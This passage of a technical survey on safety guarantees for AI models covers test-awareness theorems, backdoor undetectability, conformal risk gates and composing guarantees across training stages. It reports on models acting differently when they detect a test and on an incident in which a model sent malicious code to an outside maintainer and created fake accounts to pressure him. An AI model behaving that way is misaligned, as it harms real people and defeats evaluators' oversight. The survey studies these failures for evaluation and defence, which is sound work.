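The certified changes are tiny, however, and an attacker can easily reword a whole message. A certificate for replaced words doesn't cover inserted or reordered ones. The certificate also guarantees only that the label stays the same, even when it should change. For example, changing "ibuprofen" to "paracetamol" can turn a dangerous question from someone on a blood thinner into a fairly safe one.

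The method has a worse problem with drug interactions. If the danger depends on two drug names that each appear once in 100 words, only about 0.9% of copies contain both, so the filter would rarely receive the combination it is supposed to catch.

### When the model can tell a test from real use

The discussion so far has treated the model as a fixed rule applied to different inputs. But a test can also contain clues that it is a test, such as an artificial scenario or an unusual system prompt, and the model's behaviour may depend on them. A model could have learned to behave differently in settings that resemble its safety training, without any intention to deceive.

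Santos-Grueiro (2026) states the resulting problem as a theorem in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. If two policies give the same probabilities to every reply in every situation the evaluation can produce, but behave differently elsewhere, no analysis of the test records can tell them apart, even with unlimited repetitions. The probability of a test record is the product of the probabilities of each question and each reply in it. The same procedure generates the questions for both policies, and both give each reply the same probability, so every record is equally likely under either policy.

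The proof is almost immediate, because the theorem assumes that two such policies exist. The theorem is useful because it identifies what more testing of the same kind can't fix. Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result and does not argue that behavioural tests are useless.

In a simulation in the paper, an agent crosses a grid with deadly lava. The safe bridge has visible guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts. One policy avoids the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut when there are few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs, the first policy failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, where guardrails were present only half the time, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48%.

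Eight failures in 100,000 runs give a 95% upper limit of about 0.014% on the failure rate. That limit was correct for the test layouts, but the failure rate in use was more than 3,000 times the limit. The total variation bound would have shown that this was possible. Half the layouts in use had no guardrails, so the total variation distance between the test layouts and those in use is at least 0.5, and the bound allows a failure rate of 50%.

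Santos-Grueiro also trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to output one label when its system prompt indicated a test and another when it indicated real use. The model chose the correct label on every held-out prompt, but only 16% of the time when the system prompts were reworded. This shows that training can make a language model switch policies on a cue, though here the switch depended heavily on exact wording.

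### How weak must the clues be?

Santos-Grueiro bounds the difference in behaviour by the amount of information the model receives about whether it is in a test:

total variation distance between its actions in tests and in use ≤ √(2I)

Here I is the mutual information between the clues and the setting, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), when tests and real use are equally likely. With one bit, the model could tell for certain which setting it is in. With a hundredth of a bit, its behaviour could differ between tests and real use by up to 12 percentage points. To guarantee a difference below 1 in 100,000, the clues must carry less than a ten-billionth of a bit.

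No staged test can plausibly meet that standard. The chain can instead let the assistant answer real customers and afterwards use a random number generator to choose which conversations to grade. Nothing in a conversation can reveal whether it will be graded, because the chain hasn't chosen yet. The usual bound applies to the assistant's replies over that period, whether or not the assistant can recognise artificial tests.

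However, real customers receive any harmful replies before graders see them. The result also applies only to the period sampled. An assistant could pass and still behave differently after a certain date or in response to a phrase nobody has used yet.

### How well do models recognise tests?

Researchers usually measure test recognition by showing a model transcripts and asking which came from tests. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

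*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues that used 1,000 transcripts and nine leading models. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools. For their own benchmark, Li and colleagues collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of the three families of closed models, the newest did best.

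An AUROC of 0.89 is possible only if the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 0.53. Even if the model never failed in tests, the basic bound would allow it to fail in 53% of real cases. This calculation covers one collection of transcripts, whose real-use half came from public sources and may not resemble any company's traffic. Some of the difference also reflects which models wrote the transcripts. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, this explained about 11% of the variation in scores.

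A model that recognises a test when asked may not act on that recognition. Li and colleagues treat their measure as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, assuming that models answer honestly. But they cite several studies in which changing a model's internal signals of test recognition changed its behaviour on safety tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open-weight models it examined distinguished internally between tests and real use. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable.

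### The AI Security Institute's July incident

Test results can be harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested, as an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 shows. During a hacking exercise with real internet access, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise. It also created fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve the code. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs.

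*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), published by AISI in October, examines an incident in which Mythos 5 described its real targets as simulated, and so mistook reality for part of a test. The researchers replayed the incident without internet access, using another program to simulate the results of the model's actions. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the model's summary of its earlier work, suggesting that the maintainer was real and outside the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 samples.

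Asking a model which actions would be wrong is therefore a poor substitute for testing what it does. Five of the other six models in this experiment showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions.

The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, measuring how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Developer | Model | Share of runs with an attempt |
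|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently credit the improvement to alignment, because the newer models also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs.

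A model that recognises a simulation can also behave worse than it would in reality. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it might attack less often if it believed real people were involved. The measured attack rate could therefore be too high or too low, and a larger sample wouldn't show which.

Even without this problem, the zeros would be modest evidence. If the 100 scenarios were independent random draws, zero attempts would put the 95% upper limit on the attempt rate at about 3%. An automated generator produced the scenarios, so that limit would apply only to the kinds of scenario it produces. In GPT-5.5's outputs, the stated reason for stopping was also usually a practical obstacle, so its rate might not stay at zero where attacks are easier.

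### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

If behavioural tests are inconclusive, a developer might inspect the model itself. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved limits on this approach too, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. When a client pays someone else to train a classifier, the trainer can plant a backdoor and keep a secret key. Anyone with the key can slightly alter any input to get a chosen label. Without the key, no efficient procedure that only queries the classifier can find even one input on which it differs from an honestly trained version.

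This theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as does much of internet security. A second theorem covers a client who can read all the weights and the training data, but only for a simple type of network with random features. It assumes that a problem related to lattice-based cryptography is hard. It doesn't cover large language models, so it leaves open whether inspecting their weights could reveal a backdoor.

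The pharmacy chain's bound is consistent with both theorems. Ordinary customers would almost never type a message that activates such a backdoor, so the backdoor would hardly change the average failure rate. The theorems do undermine the claim that no input causes harm, especially if the trainer chooses some of the inputs.

### Do impossibility theorems forbid a guarantee?

Several recent preprints argue more broadly that nobody can certify alignment. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, combines three results that such arguments often use:

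| Result | What it covers | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | All programs, with unlimited time and memory | One procedure that correctly decides, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property |
| NP-hardness of verifying neural networks | All networks of a common type, at every size | A fast procedure that is right for every network, unless P = NP |
| Agarwal's "statistical barrier" | All systems in a broad class, over all inputs | Certainty about every input after checking only some of them |

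Agarwal derives a trilemma from these. No procedure can be at once sound (never certifying a misaligned system), complete (certifying every aligned one) and tractable (running in time that grows at most polynomially with the system's size). Any two are possible. For example, a procedure that certifies everything is complete and tractable but not sound.

The first two results concern procedures that must work for every system, so they don't show that any particular system is impossible to certify. Agarwal's example of a proper guarantee is a proof that a sorting algorithm always puts a list in order. Programmers write such algorithms in languages to which Rice's theorem applies, but the proofs are still valid because each concerns a single program.

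Agarwal also acknowledges that Rice's theorem doesn't cover today's language models, since they have limited context and numerical precision. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context limit of 1,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible full-length inputs, a finite number but far too many to check in practice. Bounding the failure rate doesn't require checking them all, because 300,000 random conversations are enough no matter how many are possible.

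The statistical bound is consistent with the trilemma because it guarantees neither perfect soundness nor completeness. An unsafe assistant has up to a 5% chance of passing, and, as calculated earlier, an assistant ten times better than the target would still fail the chain's 300,000-conversation test 26% of the time.

Agarwal's illustration of the statistical barrier is weaker than the theorem. Each system in it takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number exceeds a threshold θ. A system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a tester who never tries one can't tell them apart. But a tester who knows the standard can separate them by trying 0.05. About 1,300 random inputs would also separate them, with roughly a 5% chance of error either way. The proof of the accompanying lower bound avoids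 this weakness by placing the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems after the tester has chosen the inputs.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper who must decide from a program's code whether to let it run. One example is a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden only if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Watching a program can reveal a violation, but no procedure can confirm the safety of every safe program when programs may run forever.

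A time limit makes every case decidable, although some cases take about as long to check as the limit itself. Pérez-Acle says the theorems concern worst cases and give no probability of harm. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficult cases were "adversarial rather than typical".

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves that no algorithm can decide safety for all sufficiently expressive systems, or predict for all of them whether safety will survive self-modification. These theorems don't support the paper's broader claim that no algorithm can certify the safety of any truly general system, because an algorithm that fails on some systems can succeed on others. The paper also includes the caveat that the safety of one fixed, finite system is decidable, though it may be impractical to compute.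 The result about self-modification has a practical counterpart in released assistants, where a test of one version does not cover the next.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the boldest claims, calling perfect safety through machine learning "logically impossible". It argues, among other things, that teaching a model a safety rule requires a complete set of examples, which nobody can write without already knowing the whole rule. This argument fails if the model only has to learn the rule approximately, because Valiant's theory of learning shows that a limited random sample is often enough for that.

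Another argument is that safe policies have "measure zero", meaning that a policy chosen at random from a continuous range would almost never be safe. Training doesn't choose policies at random, so this argument doesn't rule out training finding a safe one. Yao also defines safety as causing no catastrophic harm on any possible input. The paper extends its claims to systems that are allowed some error, but its result on the difficulty of verification still concerns procedures that must handle the worst case. That result doesn't prevent the pharmacy chain from bounding how often one assistant fails on conversations drawn from the chain's own customers.

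## Can a risk limit be enforced while the system runs?

A developer can reduce an assistant's failures after release by checking each reply or action and blocking those that don't pass. Conformal methods use labelled past cases to set how strict the check should be, so that errors stay within a chosen limit on average. They work with any model, but meeting a very strict limit may require blocking almost everything.

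### Setting a threshold by rank

Suppose the pharmacy chain wants its assistant to pass urgent messages, such as a suspected overdose, to a human pharmacist. A classifier gives every message an urgency score, and the chain wants to miss at most 5% of urgent messages. Split conformal prediction, the simplest conformal method, takes three steps:

1. Score 999 past messages that pharmacists labelled urgent and that nobody used to train the classifier.
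2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and set the threshold at the 50th.
3. Pass on every new message that scores at or above the threshold.

This works because the next urgent message is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 when its score is ranked with the 999 old ones from lowest to highest, provided all 1,000 messages are exchangeable and no scores tie. The system misses the new message only if it scores below the 50th-lowest old score, which puts its rank at 50 or lower. The probability of this is 50/1,000, or 5%. With n cases and a limit of α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1) × α, rounded down.

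The proof requires no assumptions about the classifier. If its scores were random, the system would still miss only 5% of urgent messages, but it would also send the pharmacist about 95% of the non-urgent ones. A better classifier gives the same guarantee while sending the pharmacist fewer non-urgent messages.

Conformal risk control extends this to any loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. If Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on past case i at threshold λ, the developer picks the least cautious λ for which

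(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. The extra 1 accounts for the worst possible loss on that case. As *Conformal Policy Control* explains, the proof compares the real threshold with one chosen by someone who already knows the next case's loss and can use all n + 1 cases. With that threshold, the average loss over those cases is at most α, and because the cases are exchangeable, so is the expected loss on the next one. The real threshold is at least as cautious, so its expected loss is no higher.

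### Withholding answers

A language model can meet such a limit by declining to answer when its uncertainty is too high. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, Chen and Li (2026) measure uncertainty by how low a probability the model assigned to the least likely tenth of the tokens in its answer. They calibrated the threshold on 300 maths problems with a limit of 6.5%. The rule allows at most 18 wrong answers among the 300, since (18 + 1)/301 is about 6.3% and one more would exceed the limit.

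On 300 new problems from the same benchmark, the threshold reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's wrong answers from 30.3% of problems to 5.8%, and its correct answers from 29.3% to 16.7%. About a quarter of the answers it still gave were wrong, and that rate matters more than the 5.8% to someone who has just received an answer. The limit allows this because it applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model declined.

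The threshold also has to be calibrated on problems similar to those it will be used on. Chen and Li calibrated it for a smaller model on an easier collection, where the model made so few mistakes that the rule withheld nothing. With the same threshold on the harder benchmark, the model gave wrong answers to 9.8% of problems.

### Removing doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, shorten answers instead. They split each answer into separate claims, score the claims and delete those below a threshold. To set that threshold, they find the lowest one that would have removed all the false claims from each past answer, then apply the rank rule to those values. The next shortened answer is free of false claims with probability at least 1 − α. In one test with GPT-4, this raised the share of fully correct answers from 30% to 80% while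 keeping most of the claims.

Stricter limits remove far more. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, applied the method to GPT-6 Luna, which searched Wikipedia before answering questions from three public collections. With a 5% limit on answers containing an unsupported claim, they found:

| Question set | Claims kept | Answers with any content left | Fully supported before filtering | Fully supported among non-empty answers |
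|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 24% | 36% | 81% | 95% |
| Natural Questions | 11% | 17% | 65% | 89% |
| TriviaQA | 43% | 51% | 85% | 96% |

Empty answers count as fully supported, which raises the share of fully supported answers on Natural Questions to about 98%. Among answers that still had content, 11% contained an unsupported claim.

The filter probably removed more claims than necessary because the calibration set had only 30 questions. With so few, a 5% limit requires the highest of the 30 thresholds, so a single bad answer determines how much the system deletes. At a 10% limit, the filter kept between 36% and 70% of claims. GPT-6 Luna also judged which claims were supported, so the limit applies only to support as judged by that model.

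The pair's earlier paper, *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), reports similar losses with older models, which kept 4% to 31% of claims at the same limit. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found that the guarantee broke down when the questions changed or misleading material appeared alongside the evidence.

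For the pharmacy chain, deleting claims could make a reply more dangerous. Suppose a reply says that ibuprofen relieves back pain and that people on blood thinners should avoid it. If the filter deletes only the warning, the reply meets the factuality limit because everything left is true, but the omission could harm a customer who takes blood thinners.

### What the average leaves open

The 5% limit on missed urgent messages applies to an average over possible next messages and over the calibration sets of 999 that the chain might have collected. Once the chain has set a threshold, the true miss rate is fixed and can be above 5%. If no scores are tied, about 48% of calibration sets this size produce a threshold that misses more than 5% of urgent messages. The excess is usually small, since 95% of sets give a miss rate between about 3.7% and 6.4%.

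If the chain sets its threshold at the slightly stricter 39th-lowest score instead of the 50th, it can be 95% confident that the true miss rate for that particular threshold is at most 5%. This uses the same binomial calculation that gives exact limits on the failure rate from test failures.

This kind of guarantee can be much harder to get for the error rate among answers the system chooses to give. Chen and Li calculate that with a 10% limit, 90% confidence and ten candidate thresholds, the guarantee requires at least 44 such answers, even if all are correct. On the harder maths benchmark, their procedure issued a certificate in only 3 of 72 settings, all with a limit of 30%.

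As in the earlier example of 1,000 mostly unsafe models, if a procedure rarely issues certificates, many of those it does issue can be false. If it certifies 10% of attempts and its theorem allows false certificates in 5% of attempts, up to half of its certificates could be false. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), a paper on selecting safe training data for learned controllers, recommends reporting this ratio of allowed false certificates to certificates issued with every certificate. In its experiments, a more obvious estimate put the chance that a certified selection was out of specification at 4% on average, but the real figure was 43%.

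An average over customers can also hide poor service to some of them. If 10% of urgent messages are in Spanish, the system could miss 32% of those and 2% of the rest and still meet the 5% limit. The usual remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group. With 99 urgent Spanish messages, the chain would use the fifth-lowest of their scores, and the 5% limit would then hold for urgent Spanish messages alone.

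*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) applies this remedy to software commands that a model issues. A command has several fields, and the average error can be acceptable even when a rare but critical field, such as the account that receives a payment, is often wrong. Separate thresholds for each type of field prevent this if each type has enough labelled cases. A guarantee for each individual customer or action requires additional assumptions or more conservative bounds.

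### Staying close to a trusted policy

A developer who has improved an assistant may want to release the new version without first testing how often it causes harm. *Conformal Policy Control* does this by limiting how far the new policy can depart from one that already meets the limit. It caps the probability of each response at β times its probability under the trusted policy, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

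π_β(y | x) ∝ min(π_new(y | x), β × π_trusted(y | x))

Suppose the trusted policy gives replies A, B and C with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the new policy gives them with 20%, 40% and 40%. With β = 5, the cap lowers only C, from 40% to 5%. After rescaling, the system gives A 31% of the time, B 62% and C 8%. A very small β gives back the trusted policy, and a very large one gives the new policy.

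To choose β, the method takes responses from the trusted policy whose harmfulness is already known, and reweights them to represent the capped policy, as in importance sampling. It raises β step by step and stops before the weighted average loss, plus an allowance for the worst possible next case, exceeds the limit α. For losses between 0 and 1, and α of at most one half, the theorem then gives

expected loss ≤ α + (1 − α) × ε

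Here ε is the typical relative change in the chosen β when one calibration case replaces another. With a limit of 5% and ε of 1%, the bound is just under 6%. But with the chain's limit of 1 in 100,000, even an ε of 0.1% would raise the bound to about 100 times the limit.

The theorem also requires that the trusted policy meets the limit, that customers keep asking the same mix of questions, and that the developer can calculate each policy's response probabilities. For the chain, the first condition means someone must already have done the large test on the older assistant. The exact weights involve every possible ordering of the calibration data, so the researchers approximated them, and the theorem does not strictly cover the version they ran.

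The approximation still worked well in the experiments. In one, a small language model proposed sequences in a synthetic version of a protein-design problem. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals eventually broke the design rules. The method kept the rate near the chosen limits, and some moderate limits produced slightly better designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. But those limits were above 60%, so the experiment is weak evidence about rare harms.

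### When the limit forces the system to block everything

Agents act as well as write replies, and some of their actions, such as sending money, are hard to undo. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) develops a theory of gates that check each proposed action before it takes effect. Ordinary software can enforce some rules exactly, such as a cap on daily spending. Other rules require judgement, such as a ban on emailing personal data to strangers. For these, a model scores how risky each action looks, and the gate blocks actions that score at or above a threshold.

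The developer sets the threshold with the rank rule, using n past violations. The most cautious threshold that doesn't block everything is the lowest of their scores. The next violation has a 1 in n + 1 chance of scoring below that and getting through. If the risk limit is below 1/(n + 1), no score is low enough, and the rule blocks every action, which satisfies the theorem but makes the agent useless.

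In Ray's experiments, 23 models each scored 97 harmless and 35 harmful instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents. Each calibration used half of the data, which included 17 or 18 harmful instructions, so the smallest limit the rule could meet without blocking everything was just over 5%. At a limit of 5%, all 23 gates blocked everything. At 10%, the gate using Gemma-2-9B missed only 1% of harmful instructions but blocked 78% of harmless ones.

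More labelled violations would help, but they are scarce when a system is fairly safe. Suppose the pharmacy chain's assistant drafts a seriously harmful reply in 1 of every 1,000 conversations. To meet the target of 1 in 100,000, a gate must miss at most 1% of these drafts, and guaranteeing that takes at least 99 labelled examples. Finding 99 real ones would take about 99,000 conversations, and examples written by staff might not resemble real ones. The chain could instead calibrate on ordinary conversations, harmful or not, but it would need 99,999 of them.

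In both cases the chain needs about a third of the 300,000 clean conversations required to certify the assistant by testing. It needs fewer because its guarantee holds on average over calibration sets rather than with 95% confidence.

### How small risks add up over a task

A limit on each step can permit a much larger risk over a whole task. If a gate lets a violation through in at most 0.1% of steps, a task of 100 steps has up to a 10% chance of including one. This follows from the union bound, by which the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the steps were independent, the figure would be about 9.5%, which is close to the bound.

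To keep the risk per task below δ over H steps, Ray calibrates the gate to miss at most δ/H of violations. For a limit of 1% over 100 steps, the gate can miss at most 0.01% of violations, and calibrating it to that rate requires at least 9,999 labelled violations. The limit holds even if the agent proposes a violation at every step. If the agent does so in only 1% of steps, the bound on the risk per task falls from 1% to 0.01%, but the developer has to establish the rate of proposed violations separately.

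Ray also proves that treating each whole task as one calibration case removes the factor of H. The loss is 1 if the gate lets any violation through during the task, and 0 otherwise. A limit of 1% per task then requires at least 99 labelled tasks, however many steps they have. Opoku and Banahene (2026) point out in *ToolChain-CRC* that only whole tasks have to be exchangeable, so the steps within a task can depend on each other in any way. For example, a bad search can lead to a bad decision. They also warn that checking only the final answer can miss errors made along the way.

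*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when developers calibrate a gate on individual steps rather than whole tasks. One harmful action in a 20-step task makes only 5% of the steps harmful, so the share of harmful steps can be low even when many tasks involve harm. On AgentDojo, a gate calibrated on the share of harmful steps stayed within its limit, but in three of the four settings the paper highlights, harm occurred in as many tasks as with no gate, between 13% and 23%. Gates calibrated on whole tasks kept the average share of harmful tasks within the limit, but at strict limits they stopped almost every task.

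Developers can also divide a risk limit unevenly among the stages of a system. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) does this for systems that pass a question through several language models. Dividing the limit according to cost improved accuracy per unit of cost by 11% to 47% on three benchmarks, compared with dividing it equally.

### When blocking changes what happens next

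Calibration data usually come from runs without a gate. But an agent that is blocked may try something else, and those runs don't show what it would try. Ray illustrates this with two agents whose logs are identical when nothing blocks them. After a block, one agent stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. A developer can't tell from any analysis of those logs which agent they have, so they can't use the logs to determine how much blocking would keep the second agent safe.

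Ray then ran an agent on the same 389 tasks with and without a gate. A strict gate prevented 34 harmful outcomes that occurred without it, but 5 others occurred only with the gate. A more lenient gate prevented 29, but 22 others occurred only with it. In a larger test of 949 tasks, the strict gate cut harmful outcomes from 45 to 4. It blocked 78% of the agent's proposed actions, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%.

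Yu and colleagues identify a case in which the old logs remain valid. If the gate does nothing until it rejects an action and then ends the run, the agent behaves up to that point exactly as it would have without the gate. Developers can therefore replay old runs to see where each threshold would have stopped them. If the gate instead sends a warning or lets the agent retry, they need to collect new runs with the gate in place.

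*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) uses logs to estimate how the environment responds to each permitted action, then bounds the risk for the worst agent that could operate behind the gate. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the logs. Because it does not rely on predicting the agent's behaviour, it stays valid if the developer replaces the model. But it is tight only if the logs contain many records of every combination of situation and action that a run could reach, which is probably unrealistic for an agent that reads and writes free text.

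More simply, the pharmacy chain could end the assistant's task at the first blocked action and hand it to a pharmacist. It could then calibrate the gate on its existing logs, as long as customers keep making similar requests, but pharmacists would have to spend time on those tasks.

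## Do guarantees for the parts add up to one for the whole?

A developer who has a bound for each stage of alignment will want to combine them into one statement about the released assistant. Combining the probabilities takes only a few lines of arithmetic, but each stage's guarantee must also establish the assumptions behind the next one. That is harder, and most guarantees don't currently do it.

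### Combining the probabilities

If each of k stages has a guarantee that fails with probability at most δ, then by the union bound, the probability that at least one guarantee fails is at most k × δ. With 95% confidence at each stage, all the guarantees hold with probability at least 80% for four stages and at least 50% for ten, but for twenty stages the lower bound falls to zero.

The union bound holds however the failures are related, and it is exact when no two guarantees ever fail together. If they always failed together, all four would hold 95% of the time. The probability that all four hold is therefore at least 80% and could be 95% or more.

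If the failures are independent, the product rule gives a slightly better result, 0.95⁴ or 81% for four stages and 60% for ten. The chain rule is exact for any events:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The 81% figure holds as long as each guarantee holds with probability at least 95% whatever happened at the earlier stages, which is a weaker condition than full independence. A developer can meet this condition for tests by drawing a fresh random sample after finishing the earlier stages. If two stages use the same labelled conversations, the developer can rely only on the union bound.

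A moderately larger test can restore the confidence lost by combining stages. For 95% confidence overall, each of four stages needs 98.75%, which raises the pharmacy chain's zero-failure test from about 300,000 conversations to 438,000. Failure rates also add up across stages, and across the steps of an agent's task.

### Following the assistant through the stages

An 80% chance that four statements are all true is useful only if the four statements together imply that the assistant is safe. For the pharmacy chain, there is a gap at every step:

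| Stage | What the chain can prove or estimate | What it needs next |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | At most 1 in 10,000 kept documents are harmful | The base model has no harmful habits or hidden triggers |
| Reward fitting | The reward model predicts at least 68.8% of labellers' choices | Its scores reflect what benefits customers |
| Policy optimisation | The reward error is small on the reference policy's replies | The error is small on the optimised policy's replies |
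| Testing | Graders find few harmful replies | Few replies are harmful |
| Release | Few replies in the pilot are harmful | Few replies next year are harmful |

Because of the first gap, the filtering result can't contribute to a guarantee for the whole pipeline: no theorem about the later stages takes the number of harmful documents as an input. Theorems about rewards and policies start from a given reference policy, whether or not it contains a backdoor.

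At the second step, the guarantee only partly covers even the labellers' choices. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's replies are dangerous and the reward model ranks every one of them above its harmless alternative. About 2% of random pairs contain exactly one dangerous reply, so these mistakes lower the model's accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. A reward model that correctly predicts 70% of choices could therefore be wrong about every dangerous reply.

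Theorems bound the third gap, but the bounds grow with the coverage coefficient and quickly become vacuous. The fourth gap can widen during training because a policy trained against a grader learns to make the mistakes the grader misses. The fifth depends on what customers ask in the future.

One fault can pass through all five stages while every guarantee holds. Suppose a few hundred web pages recommend taking two medicines together, and later research finds the combination dangerous. The pages are rare enough to pass the audit, and the base model learns the advice. Most labellers haven't heard of the research and prefer a confident reply that repeats the advice. The reward model predicts their preference correctly, and policy optimisation makes the reply more common. Graders with the same training as the labellers then approve it. A higher confidence level at any stage wouldn't prevent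 this, because every bound already holds.

### If the final test is valid, what are the other stages for?

The final test doesn't depend on any of the earlier guarantees. If graders can recognise harm and find none in 300,000 real conversations, that result supports the chain's target even if the filter removed nothing and the reward model gave random scores.

The earlier stages mainly determine whether the assistant passes. An assistant exactly at the target rate passes this test 5% of the time. At a tenth of that rate it passes 74% of the time, and at a hundredth it passes 97% of the time.

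They also affect how strongly a pass indicates that a model is safe. In the earlier example of 1,000 mostly unsafe models, most of those that passed could be unsafe. If better training made 900 of them safe, with harm rates of one in a million, about 670 safe models would pass, along with at most about five unsafe ones. A training method supported only by experiments would have the same effect if it worked equally well.

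A proof about an earlier stage is most useful for failures that the final test misses, such as a backdoor whose trigger ordinary customers almost never type. A partition-and-vote certificate for the training data applies to a particular input, however rare that input is.

Evidence from earlier stages also protects the people in the pilot. If the assistant's harm rate were 1 in 1,000 and graders read the conversations only at the end, about 300 customers would receive seriously harmful replies before anyone noticed.

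In principle, earlier guarantees could shorten the final test by supplying the prior belief that conservative Bayesian inference requires. But the bounds for reward and policy training are vacuous at the chain's scale, so they can't justify that belief.

### A stability theorem for policy training

Several recent papers try to cover more of the pipeline with a single argument. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) describe their framework in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* as end-to-end. Earlier theorems bound the error in a fitted reward and then assume exact optimisation, whereas theirs applies to the policy that gradient training actually produces.

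However, the analysis assumes that the true reward of every response is available, so it involves no human comparisons or reward-model error. It therefore doesn't address the connection between reward learning and policy training, where the chain has its second and third gaps.

The proof uses algorithmic stability. A training method is stable if replacing one of its n training prompts hardly changes how well the resulting policy does on any prompt. The policy then can't depend much on any single training prompt, so its performance on the training prompts is a good guide to its performance on new ones. Li and colleagues prove that the gap between the trained policy and the best one, measured in reward minus the KL penalty, shrinks as 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors and the effect of imperfect optimisation.

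This requires a reward that is linear in fixed features and a policy of the matching form. The main further assumption is feature coverage, which means that the training prompts must nearly span the features of every possible reply to every possible prompt, with a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. The assumption fails if replies about a new drug have features unlike any in training.

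The bound also depends on the number of training steps. With ordinary stochastic training for T steps, part of it shrinks only as T to the power of −1/8. Ignoring constants, matching the 1/√n rate for n prompts takes n⁴ steps. For 100,000 prompts, that is 10²⁰ steps, or about three million years at a million steps a second. After 100,000 steps, this part of the bound is about 0.24, compared with 0.003 for 1/√n. Real training may converge much faster than the theorem guarantees.

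Li and colleagues call the bound dimension-free because the number of features doesn't appear in its rate. That number can still affect the constant, which grows as the variance in the features' least varied direction shrinks. If feature vectors have length at most 1, their variances in all directions add up to at most 1, so with 4,096 directions covered, the smallest variance is at most 1/4,096. For 100,000 prompts, 95% confidence and rewards between −1 and 1, the formula then bounds the shortfall at no less than 290, even with perfect optimisation and the most favourable variances. The paper's own limits on the objective already imply that the shortfall can't exceed 18.

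Simulations with 24 and 32 dimensions followed the predicted rates, so the theorem may well describe how error falls as data accumulate. Li and colleagues warn that applying the theorem in safety-critical settings without allowing for a wrongly specified reward could lead people to underestimate alignment errors.

### Contracts between layers

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem of matching one component's result to the next one's assumption. An assume-guarantee contract states what a component assumes about its inputs, what it guarantees about its outputs, and with what probability. Two contracts fit together only if the first one's guarantee implies the second one's assumption. The pharmacy chain's pipeline fails this check at every step in the table above.

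They apply the idea to agents while they run. Their example is a care-home robot whose instructions are to visit three rooms, check on the residents, bring water if needed and avoid rest periods. It has three layers of checks:

1. The user layer checks the plan before the robot acts. It rejects a plan that schedules visits during rest periods or takes the robot's cameras through a bathroom.
2. The operational layer uses sensor data to check that conditions are ones in which the robot has permission to act. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way.
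3. The functional layer controls movement. It limits the force of the robot's arm and stops the robot if a resident steps into its path.

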